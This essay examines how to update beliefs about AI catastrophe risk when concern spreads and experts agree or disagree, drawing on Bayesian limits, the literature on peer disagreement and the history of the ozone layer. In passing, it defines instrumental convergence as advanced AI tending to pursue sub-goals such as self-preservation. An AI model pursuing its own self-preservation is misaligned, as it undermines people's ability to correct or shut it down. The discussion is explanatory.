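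Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. In 1631, Spee wrote that accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, but also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. Someone who used to take official silence about AI as a sign of denial, and now takes official concern as a sign of danger, is reasoning the same way.

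If the spread of concern is evidence for H, each year in which concern did not spread was evidence against H. Suppose a reader starts at 10% and thinks concern has a 30% chance of becoming mainstream in any given year if H is true, and a 15% chance if H is false. After three years in which concern stays on the fringe, their credence should have fallen to 5.8%. If concern becomes mainstream in the fourth year, their odds double and their credence rises to 11%. A reader who ignored the first three years and then doubled their odds would end at 18%.

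People probably overreact when a belief spreads as expected. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Even if it gets a week of heavy news coverage, the spread of concern that our first reader expected is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

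### Carlsmith's limits

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith applied the rule to people who become more worried each time a company releases a better AI model. Under the rule, a person should give at most a 50% chance to their credence in something later doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it rising tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% should therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If they gave it a 20% chance, those futures alone would add 2% to their average future credence, twice their present credence, and no future credence can be below zero to compensate.

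The same limits apply to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who puts the probability at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith's essay also discusses people who are waiting for a sign of respectability. A sceptic might put the risk below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Likewise, anyone who planned to take AI risk seriously once the experts did should have asked how likely that was and raised their estimate in advance.

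Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake himself. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also thought there was a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate, a change that by his own rule should have had less than a 50% chance.

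His explanation is that people can accept something intellectually without taking it in. He compares this to recruits who would have agreed that the trenches would be unpleasant but were still shocked when they got there. A reader who had long expected the wake-up might likewise have felt far more worried in September 2026, even though they had predicted everything that happened.

It is hard to say whether to trust the new feeling. Carlsmith tends to trust his later self, who has seen more. But he admits that people with a phobia of flying know a crash will seem more likely to them once they are on the plane, and that this is no reason to think it more likely now. Either way, the limits are no reason to defend an old estimate. If it was too low, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and change it. That change corrects a mistake, so someone who hadn't made the mistake would have no reason to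 copy the increase.

### When a steady rise in worry is reasonable

People who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, because they expect the evidence to show they are right. If they keep becoming more worried, their initial estimate may have been too low, or they may be counting the same evidence more than once.

Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You should therefore think there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and become more worried, but your chance of dying will then rise only from 8% to 10%.

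Beliefs about AI can follow the same pattern. Suppose that in 2020 a reader thought there was a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it came. Their estimate of the overall risk was therefore 3%, and it should rise towards 5% as human-level AI by that date comes to look inevitable. If they now put the risk at 30%, they need other evidence to justify it.

The spread of concern could be part of that evidence, as long as the reader hasn't already counted the AI progress that prompted it.

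### Beliefs that move too much

A different mistake is to become more worried with every alarming headline and calm down afterwards. Economists can detect this without knowing what the reader should have believed. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines a person's uncertainty about a claim as π(1 − π), where π is their credence, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in that credence. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. So a person who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up more certain.

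A reader with a credence of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so their expected movement over the rest of their life is at most 0.09. Suppose they go up to 30% whenever AI is in the news and back to 10% when it isn't. Each round trip adds 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, to their movement and leaves them no more certain than before. One round trip could easily be reasonable, but Augenblick and Rabin's bounds imply that a reader who started at 10% and followed Bayes' rule would have less than a 5% chance of making 21.

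A group of 3,408 volunteer forecasters gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and revised them as news came in. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the error in the second. Prices in a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and excluding very small trades reduced the excess to about 1%.

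Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the test is poor at detecting steady drift in one direction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, so a reader who goes from 1% to 10% in small steps shows very little of it. Carlsmith's limits are more useful in that case because they depend only on the reader's starting probability and the highest probability the reader reached.

### How hard acceptance was to win

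A fringe belief is held by few people, most of them outside the institutions that normally judge such claims. Most fringe alarms are false, so a fringe origin justifies a low prior. But if it is very hard for a fringe alarm to win acceptance, one that does has passed a demanding test.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fringe alarms are about real dangers, and that experts eventually accept 60% of the real ones. How strongly their acceptance suggests that a danger is real depends on how many of the 990 false alarms they also accept.

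| How experts treat fringe alarms | Real alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Chance that an accepted alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: accept 60% of real and 3% of false | 6 | 30 | 17% |
| Loose: accept 60% of real and 30% of false | 6 | 297 | 2% |
| Strict, but reconsider every year for 20 years | 10 | 452 | 2% |

Acceptance by strict experts has a likelihood ratio of 20, while acceptance by loose experts has a ratio of 2. The low prior still matters even when the experts are strict. If one in five alarms raised by government scientists were real, acceptance by strict experts would raise the probability that such an alarm is real from 20% to 83%.

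The last row shows that persistence can weaken even a strict test. If a false alarm has a 3% chance of winning acceptance each year, it has a 46% chance of doing so within 20 years. This assumes that each year is an independent attempt, which is too pessimistic, because an argument with an obvious flaw will usually fail for the same reason each time. But people have warned about intelligent machines since Alan Turing's day, and the acceptance of their warnings would be weaker evidence if it came only from repeating them until people were receptive.

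For a long time, AI researchers were hard to persuade that AI posed an existential risk ("x-risk"). In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, the AI researcher David Krueger collected sensible rules of thumb that would lead a busy colleague to ignore the danger. For example, the people raising the alarm were often outsiders, and their warnings sounded like science fiction. Krueger thought the case could look at first glance like a flat-earth theory. One commenter who knew the arguments well still found six of the rules compelling, including that people who predict disaster from new technology have usually been wrong, and that nobody can test the claim by experiment.

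Once concern about a risk has spread, critics can no longer object that only outsiders are worried, but they can still object that past predictions of technological doom were wrong.

The public was probably easier to persuade than the researchers, since films had made the idea familiar. Suppose the probability that an alarm is real reaches 17% after strict experts accept it, and the public then has a 90% chance of becoming worried if the alarm is real and a 70% chance if it is not. Public concern would raise the probability only to 21%. It would be even weaker evidence if it came first, because pressure from voters and journalists might make experts less strict.

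### Remembered outsiders

Experts have sometimes ignored outsiders who later proved right, and people who favour fringe warnings like to cite these cases. But people remember them because the outsiders were right. Suppose people still tell the stories of 8 of the 10 real alarms above, but only 12 of the 990 false ones. Then 40% of the alarms they remember were real, and a reader who judged from those stories would start with a 40% probability that a fringe warning is real, when it should be 1%.

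Collections of false alarms have the opposite bias. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. *Existential risk I don't get it*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a sound argument and recommends a website that documents such panics. The website's examples include fears that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. A website about panics will leave out the warnings that came true, so we can't use it to estimate how often warnings are false. For that we would need a list made before anyone knew which warnings would come true.

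Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose 90 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones try to predict a market crash. Crashes are rare and hard to foresee, so each careful forecaster has only a 2% chance of predicting a crash that happens. The reckless ones predict a crash half the time, whatever the evidence. When a crash happens, about two careful forecasters and five reckless ones will have predicted it, so most of the forecasters who gain a reputation for foresight will be reckless.

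Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts for the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The economists who had major successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that awards for the best forecaster could go to "a procession of cranks".

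The people who worried about AI early made some correct predictions, but we can't tell how good their judgment is without also knowing how many of their other bold predictions failed.

### A consistency test for early believers

Some people were already worried about AI when most experts dismissed the danger. Those who gave that dismissal no weight can't consistently give full weight to the experts' agreement now.

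Suppose experts who consider the question have a 60% chance of becoming worried if H is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2, and their dismissal 40/70, or 0.57. Someone who would put H at 10% without knowing what experts think should put it at 6% while they dismiss it and at 18% once they change their minds. An early believer who stayed at 10% while the experts were dismissive and then went up to 18% has counted their agreement as evidence but ignored their earlier dismissal.

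That believer can be consistent in two ways. One is to accept that the experts' views are informative, in which case 18% is right today but the believer was overconfident before. The other is to hold that the experts' dismissal was uninformative because they would have been equally likely to dismiss the danger whether or not it was real. But then they would also have been equally likely to agree either way, so their agreement is uninformative too and the believer should stay at 10%.

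Experts' agreement can be stronger evidence than their dismissal. If experts had a 20% chance of becoming worried when H was true and a 2% chance when it was false, their agreement would multiply the odds of H by 10, while their dismissal would reduce them by only about a fifth. An early believer could then have almost ignored the dismissal without being inconsistent.

The same test applies to sceptics who used to cite experts' dismissal of a risk as a strong reason not to worry. They can't treat the experts' later concern as mere fashion unless they have a reason to think the experts have become less reliable.

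The best defence of the early believers is that the experts dismissed the danger before examining the arguments and agreed after examining them. If almost no one had examined the arguments at first, experts would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, so their dismissal would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Their later agreement could still have a ratio of 2. A believer could then go from 10% to 18% without first dropping to 6%.

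In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalls that before 2012 he had heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, but assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Earlier waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They dismissed worried outsiders as ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

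His list of rules of thumb supports the same conclusion. If a researcher dismisses AI risk only because technological doomsayers are usually wrong, a reader who already has a low prior for that reason would count the same evidence twice by lowering their credence further in response.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

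This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The survey also took place well after experts had begun to speak up, so it can't show what the earlier sceptics knew. The link between familiarity and concern could be due to self-selection, as could belief in God among philosophers of religion. Someone could also understand the argument about self-preservation without knowing its technical name.

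In the same survey, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, one of the central ideas behind that concern. At least 40% of respondents must therefore have agreed without knowing about the idea. An early believer who ignored researchers' old dismissals because those researchers didn't know the arguments should discount these respondents' agreement for the same reason.

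## Whether agreement still counts once you know the arguments

Suppose a reader has, unlike many of the experts in Field's survey, spent months on the arguments for AI risk and found them convincing. The reader then learns that other people have studied the same arguments and agreed or disagreed. If those people have no data that the reader lacks, it is not obvious that their conclusions are new evidence.

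### When an argument replaces its author

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that once you fully know the argument for a claim, it hardly matters who else believes it. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a surprising claim about rocks. If you have only their word, you should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give full technical arguments that turn out to be equally good, the geologist has at most a slight advantage.

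In probability theory, one fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night leaves it at 90%. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, Yudkowsky reasoned, the truth of a claim affects what experts believe only through the arguments and evidence for it:

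P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

The equation holds only if you know the whole argument and can judge it. Yudkowsky admitted that in practice neither condition is ever fully met. Experts are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a single step may take intuition from thirty years of experience. Robin Hanson objected in a comment that the arguments people give in public are often only a small part of what convinced them. A reply granted this but argued that people usually give authority too much weight anyway. Seventeen years later, another commenter worried about people giving authority too little weight, since popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly think they can follow the technical details.

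The arguments for AI risk don't fit the equation well. Most are made in words rather than mathematics, and they depend on guesses about systems that nobody has built, so a reader can know every step and still be unsure whether they have judged the steps correctly.

### Evidence about your own judgment

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well you have judged the evidence, rather than about the subject itself. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You solve a simple logic puzzle and then learn that you have taken a drug that makes most people worse at logic. The drug has no bearing on which answer is correct, but Christensen thinks you should now be less confident in yours.

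Learning that an equally capable person disagrees with you may have a similar effect. Christensen defended this idea in *Epistemology of disagreement* (2007), and the philosopher Adam Elga defended a precise version, the equal weight view. On this view, your probability that you are right should match how likely you would have thought you were to be right if the two of you disagreed, setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question.

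In Elga's argument, you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and each say which horse won. You think your friend is just as good a judge as you are. If you gave yourself a 70% chance of being right whenever you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. It would be absurd to reach this conclusion without ever checking a result. The same reasoning implies that a friend's agreement is a reason to trust your judgment, since their dissent is a reason to doubt it.

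In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Kelly rejects the equal weight view in favour of the total evidence view, on which what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. If two equally good judges reach opposite verdicts, the verdicts roughly cancel, but the original evidence still counts. If that evidence strongly supports the claim, both judges should lean towards the claim, though less strongly than they should have before they learned they disagreed.

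Kelly illustrates the other half of the view with a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to colleagues one at a time, each of whom declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but the mathematician would be unreasonable to stay practically certain of it. A single colleague's rejection should lower the mathematician's confidence only somewhat, because a real proof is very strong evidence. As more colleagues independently reject it, their verdicts eventually outweigh the proof.

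This seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who can't tell which of the two judges read the evidence correctly. Telling is easier with a proof, which you can recheck line by line, than with an argument about how a superhuman AI system would behave.

Kelly had been more sceptical in 2005. He accepted that a reasonable person's belief is evidence about what their evidence supports, but doubted that it was further evidence for the belief itself if you already had all their evidence. H, the serious-risk hypothesis, is a claim about what today's evidence supports, so other people's beliefs can be evidence for H even on Kelly's stricter view.

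### Three people check the arguments

Suppose a reader judges arguments like these correctly 70% of the time, whether or not H is true. The reader gives H a credence of 50% before studying the arguments, then concludes that they support it. This should raise the reader's credence to 70%. Three other people, who are also right 70% of the time, study the same arguments separately and all reach the same conclusion. If the four make their mistakes independently, each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Together they bring the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1, a credence of 97%.

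The checkers' agreement raises the reader's credence by making it less likely that the reader misjudged the arguments, even though they have supplied no new facts about AI.

The table shows how the result depends on the reader's reliability and on whether the checkers think alike. The chance that the three checkers learned the same way of judging such arguments, and so were bound to give the same verdict, is 50% in the fourth column and 100% in the last.

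| Reader's reliability | After the reader's own verdict | Three separate checkers agree | Checkers might think alike | Checkers do think alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 92.7% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| 70% | 70% | 96.7% | 88.2% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's equation describes the bottom row, where a perfect judge who knows the arguments learns nothing from anyone else. In the top row, the reader's verdict is no better than a coin toss, so all the evidence comes from the checkers. Most people are somewhere in between, and the less reliable they are, the more they can learn from others who agree with them.

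The reader should stay at 70% if the checkers had the same teacher as the reader and would have reached the reader's verdict whatever it was. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction about meaning that most of those trained at Harvard rejected. Cohen could not believe this was an accident.

The starting point matters again here. A reader who gave H 10% before studying the arguments would be at 21% after reaching their own verdict, and at 77% after three separate checkers agreed with it. If the three checkers always gave the same verdict as one another, the reader would reach only 38%.

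Suppose instead that all three separate checkers disagree with the reader who started at 50%. The reader's credence should then fall from 70% to about 16%. But people often overrate their own judgment. If this reader wrongly believed they were right 95% of the time, they would end at 60% instead of 16% if all three disagreed, and at 99.6% instead of 96.7% if all three agreed. Overconfidence therefore causes a much larger error when others disagree.

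A reader has to guess the 70% from their record in other subjects, where the arguments may have been easier.

### Whether a verdict can stand in for the evidence

The calculation uses the reader's verdict as a summary of everything they know about the arguments, which Weatherson thinks is a mistake. Someone who has judged a body of evidence arguably has two things to go on, the evidence and the fact that they judged it as they did. But counting both looks like counting the evidence twice. One solution is that the judgment screens off the evidence, so that only the judgment counts.

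Weatherson illustrates this with a detective who looks for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at the crime scene. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. If judgments screen evidence, you can likewise forget your arguments once you have a verdict. Weatherson argues that the equal weight view needs this principle. Without it, you could use your correct reading of the evidence to conclude that your friend had made a mistake and was a worse judge than you had thought.

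He thinks the principle is false. Suppose you know that every robin in a wood has a ring on its leg, and that a certain bird is not a ringed robin. Together these facts prove that the bird is not a robin. If you then learn that you have taken Christensen's drug, you still know both facts, and they still prove the conclusion.

Both sides are partly right. The drugged person does have a proof, but also has a good reason to doubt that it is one. The calculation can accommodate part of Weatherson's view by estimating the reader's reliability according to how clear a step seems. A reader who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time when a step seems as plain as the one about the robin, and 60% of the time when it seems merely plausible. In Kelly's example, a group of diners is splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, and a friend who is normally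 as good at arithmetic says $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can safely ignore your friend's answer. Few steps in the arguments for or against AI risk are that clear, so a reader will rarely be justified in ignoring a capable critic.

### How far to defer

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than most philosophers who favour equal weight by arguing that, on nearly every question, your own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally good judge. For example, if Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% confident, an onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%. Over ten thousand such trees, averaging would give smaller errors than siding with either of them, so Adam and Beatrice should also settle on 60%. The average still takes account of Adam's reasons,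 such as the shape of the leaves, because his 80% already reflects them. If he moved the average back towards his own view, he would count those reasons twice.

Multiplying two people's odds can be better than averaging their opinions, and would give 73% for Adam and Beatrice. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the multiplication rule that Easwaran and colleagues proposed in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, at least for opinions about objective chances. That makes sense if Adam saw the leaves and Beatrice saw the bark, but not if both saw the whole tree and interpreted it differently.

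When other people know much more than you, Lewis thinks you should barely count your own view, just as you would ignore a sundial if you had an atomic clock. He answers the common objection that experts are biased by asking how amateurs are better, since they may have the same biases and less knowledge. If you think you have found an argument the experts have missed, he recommends showing it to them. If they are not persuaded, it was probably weaker than you thought.

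One objection is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as strong as this one. Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, so its supporters have to decide what to do when their equals reject it. Lewis would be modest about everything except modesty itself, and he admits that this exception is inelegant.

Yudkowsky attacked deference more generally in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that you can often tell from a field's incentives where its experts will go wrong, and that an outsider can do better there. His main example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economics blogs, he concluded that its policy was costing the country trillions of dollars, and he believed that Japan's growth after a change of policy had proved him right. Lewis replies that even the best contrarians seem to be right more often than chance but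 still wrong more often than not, which a single success does not disprove.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger where expertise is missing than where it is corrupt. Lewis himself gives an example from the early 1940s, when experts on explosives would probably have denied that anyone was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have disagreed. Someone who wanted to defer to "the experts" would still have had to decide which group to ask. AI risk presents the same problem. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but the danger also depends on economics, politics and military power. AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

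### What people disagree about

If people disagreed about AI risk because they knew different facts, the reader could ask for those facts and judge them directly. But if they judge the same facts differently, there may be no further facts to ask for, and their verdicts are evidence about the arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with many of the field's best-known figures.

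They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI and to break each summary into conclusions and their premises. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

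On extinction risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the models judged that 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The models then looked for premises that could not both be true, and marked a disagreement as a root if settling another disagreement would not resolve it.

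| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests cited many facts but disagreed about them only half as often as their share of the premises would suggest. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. Their three root disagreements were over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in developing countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. The models classified the last disagreement as factual, but it is mainly about which past cases are relevant, so the true share of factual disputes may be even lower than 19%.

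One reason for caution is that the two doctoral students who accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation were checking the extraction, not the later sorting of disagreements. Podcast guests are also not typical experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Many of the paired speakers had never debated each other, and might have settled some of their differences if they had.

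For our question, the method's most serious limit is that it finds only claims that contradict each other. If one guest has seen an alarming experiment and another has never heard of it, their premises may not contradict each other, even though the missing fact explains their disagreement. The study shows that people seldom dispute the facts they mention, but not that they all know the same ones. It is also hard to say when two people have "the same evidence". Easwaran and colleagues point out that two people can look at the same chick and respond to different cues without being able to name them.

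An earlier project that Koçak and colleagues discuss provides better evidence that the facts are shared. Opposing experts spent months examining one another's views on AI risk. They had every chance to exchange facts, but their views barely converged. The organizers also concluded that the experts differed mainly in their forecasts and their models of cause and effect.

If this is right, another person's agreement is mainly evidence about the quality of the arguments, and it is strongest for the steps that person is qualified to judge. A computer security specialist who accepts the case for AI risk has tested the claims about countermeasures more thoroughly than the claims about how fast AI will improve. The agreement of a researcher who has run unpublished experiments may also reflect facts that the reader doesn't know.

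### Reporting an independent impression

Deference creates a problem for anyone who later tries to count opinions. Lewis shows this by continuing the story of the tree. Beatrice averages her 40% with Adam's 80% and announces 60%, while Adam still says 80%. Charlie, whose own reading of the evidence is also 40%, averages it with the two figures he has heard and announces 60% too. The average of the three people's own readings is only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 60% already included Adam's opinion, so he counted that opinion one and a half times.

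The error gets worse as more people join. If everyone who follows also has a reading of 40% and averages it with all the earlier announcements, they will all announce 60%. After a hundred people, their own readings average 40.4%, but an outsider would see near-unanimous support for 60%, a figure none of them had reached from the evidence.

People on the Effective Altruism Forum and related websites try to avoid this by reporting two figures. An independent impression is what you believe without deferring to anyone, and an all-things-considered belief also takes other people's opinions into account. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson. He complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

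A researcher might say, for example, that they would put the risk at 30% based on the arguments alone, but that they believe it is 15% because many good judges are less worried. Someone combining several people's views should use the 30%, because the 15% already includes those other judges' opinions. The researcher should use the 15% when deciding what to do. Lewis adds that keeping the two numbers separate lets people go on developing unpopular ideas without having to believe those ideas are probably right. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own theories but says that anyone made dictator should follow the consensus.

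Few of the AI researchers who give a probability of catastrophe say whether it is only their own impression or also includes deference to their colleagues' views. If a well-known estimate such as 10% is partly deference to colleagues who also say 10%, a reader who counts each researcher's estimate separately will make Charlie's mistake of counting the same evidence more than once.

The distinction between impressions and beliefs is also not very sharp. Hanson asked in 2009 whether something you recently looked up in an encyclopedia is your impression or your belief, and whether the answer changes if you only vaguely remember looking it up long ago. Much of what anyone knows about AI came from other people in a similar way. Two researchers persuaded by the same book can honestly report independent impressions that contain the same mistake. Asking researchers for their impressions keeps a reader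 from counting deference as judgment, but the reader still has to find out what the researchers read.

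## Past risk beliefs whose spread followed the evidence

Few experts separate their own impressions from what they have picked up from colleagues, so an outsider usually sees only that the experts agree. Philosophers of science have proposed tests for when such agreement is good evidence. Ozone depletion and global warming are useful cases for trying these tests because the worries proved justified and we can date both the evidence and the changes of opinion.

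### Tests for a trustworthy consensus

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that we should trust a consensus if shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts can also agree by luck, because something has misled them all, or because agreement suits them. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

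Miller sets three conditions for ruling out these other explanations. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim, several kinds of evidence must appear to support it, and the experts must be socially diverse, including in who funds them. A consensus can meet each condition to a different degree. In Bayesian terms, meeting a condition lowers the probability that the experts would have agreed if the claim were false.

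Different kinds of evidence are not enough if they could all be biased by the same source. Suppose disease statistics and chemical tests both suggest that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and you then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for all the studies. The companies might have brought about the same agreement whether or not passive smoking was harmful.

People with different motives can also make the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. Miller points out that an influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, that physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and that drug companies earned more from years of antacids than they could from one course of antibiotics. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all favoured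 the acid theory.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, writing about global warming, particularly emphasizes separate lines of evidence. Thermometers, ice cores and the physics of gases can each mislead, but they are unlikely to mislead in the same way, so a new method can make experts' errors less correlated.

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* (2023), the philosopher Peter Vickers defends a simpler test from his 2022 book on "future-proof" science. A claim passes if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging and, if asked, call it an established scientific fact. Those scientists must also have substantially diverse perspectives. Vickers says that no claim in the history of science has passed this test and later turned out to be false.

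Nineteenth-century physics seems to be a counterexample, because physicists overwhelmingly accepted Newton's laws, which fail at speeds close to that of light. Vickers replies that these physicists didn't meet the diversity condition, since they were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that he can make the test as strict as he likes, because passing it is meant to be sufficient for lasting knowledge, not necessary.

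That reply protects the test but makes it less useful. If we can make the test stricter whenever a counterexample appears, the lack of counterexamples is little evidence that it works. A more varied group of physicists would probably have made the same mistake anyway, since nobody had done the necessary experiments at very high speeds. Vickers suggests that such a group would at least have been more cautious about calling the laws established facts, which is possible but hard to check.

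For someone judging a risk, the bigger limitation is that a danger passes the test only when 95% of scientists call it an established fact, and by then it is hardly in dispute. A danger that fails the test could still be real. Miller's conditions are vaguer, but a reader can apply them while opinion is still changing.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock had already shown that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, but nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone.

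The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but lobbied to delay regulation until the science was clearer. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes its chairman as calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in July 1975. A trade magazine implied that Rowland and Molina were KGB agents, according to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*.

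According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the US National Academy of Sciences in 1976 supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, but advised the government to wait before regulating. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols two years later. The Academy's estimates of the eventual ozone loss changed repeatedly. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a new panel had raised the figure from 7.5% to 16.5%, while a report by the British government expressed doubt that such estimates meant much. The Academy's 1982 and 1983 reports suggested only 2–4%.

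Measurements were reassuring too. An assessment in the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) archive describes three groups, one of them at DuPont, that looked for a trend in ozone between 1970 and 1979. All three found a slight increase, too small to distinguish from no change. Public interest faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Models had predicted only a gradual decline over many decades. Some scientists blamed chlorine, and others blamed natural causes, such as winds that carried in air with little ozone.

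In August and September 1987, researchers flew aircraft from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole to find out whether chlorine or winds had caused it. They measured chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. On 23 August, as sunlight was returning after the polar winter, chlorine monoxide was already plentiful inside the hole, but ozone there had fallen by only about 15% (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989, *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*). Data published by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, show that by 16 September ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex* reports that chlorine monoxide reached about a hundred times its normal level. Winds could have explained the loss of ozone, but not why it occurred where chlorine monoxide was high.

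That same day, 16 September, governments in Montreal signed a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They agreed to act before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

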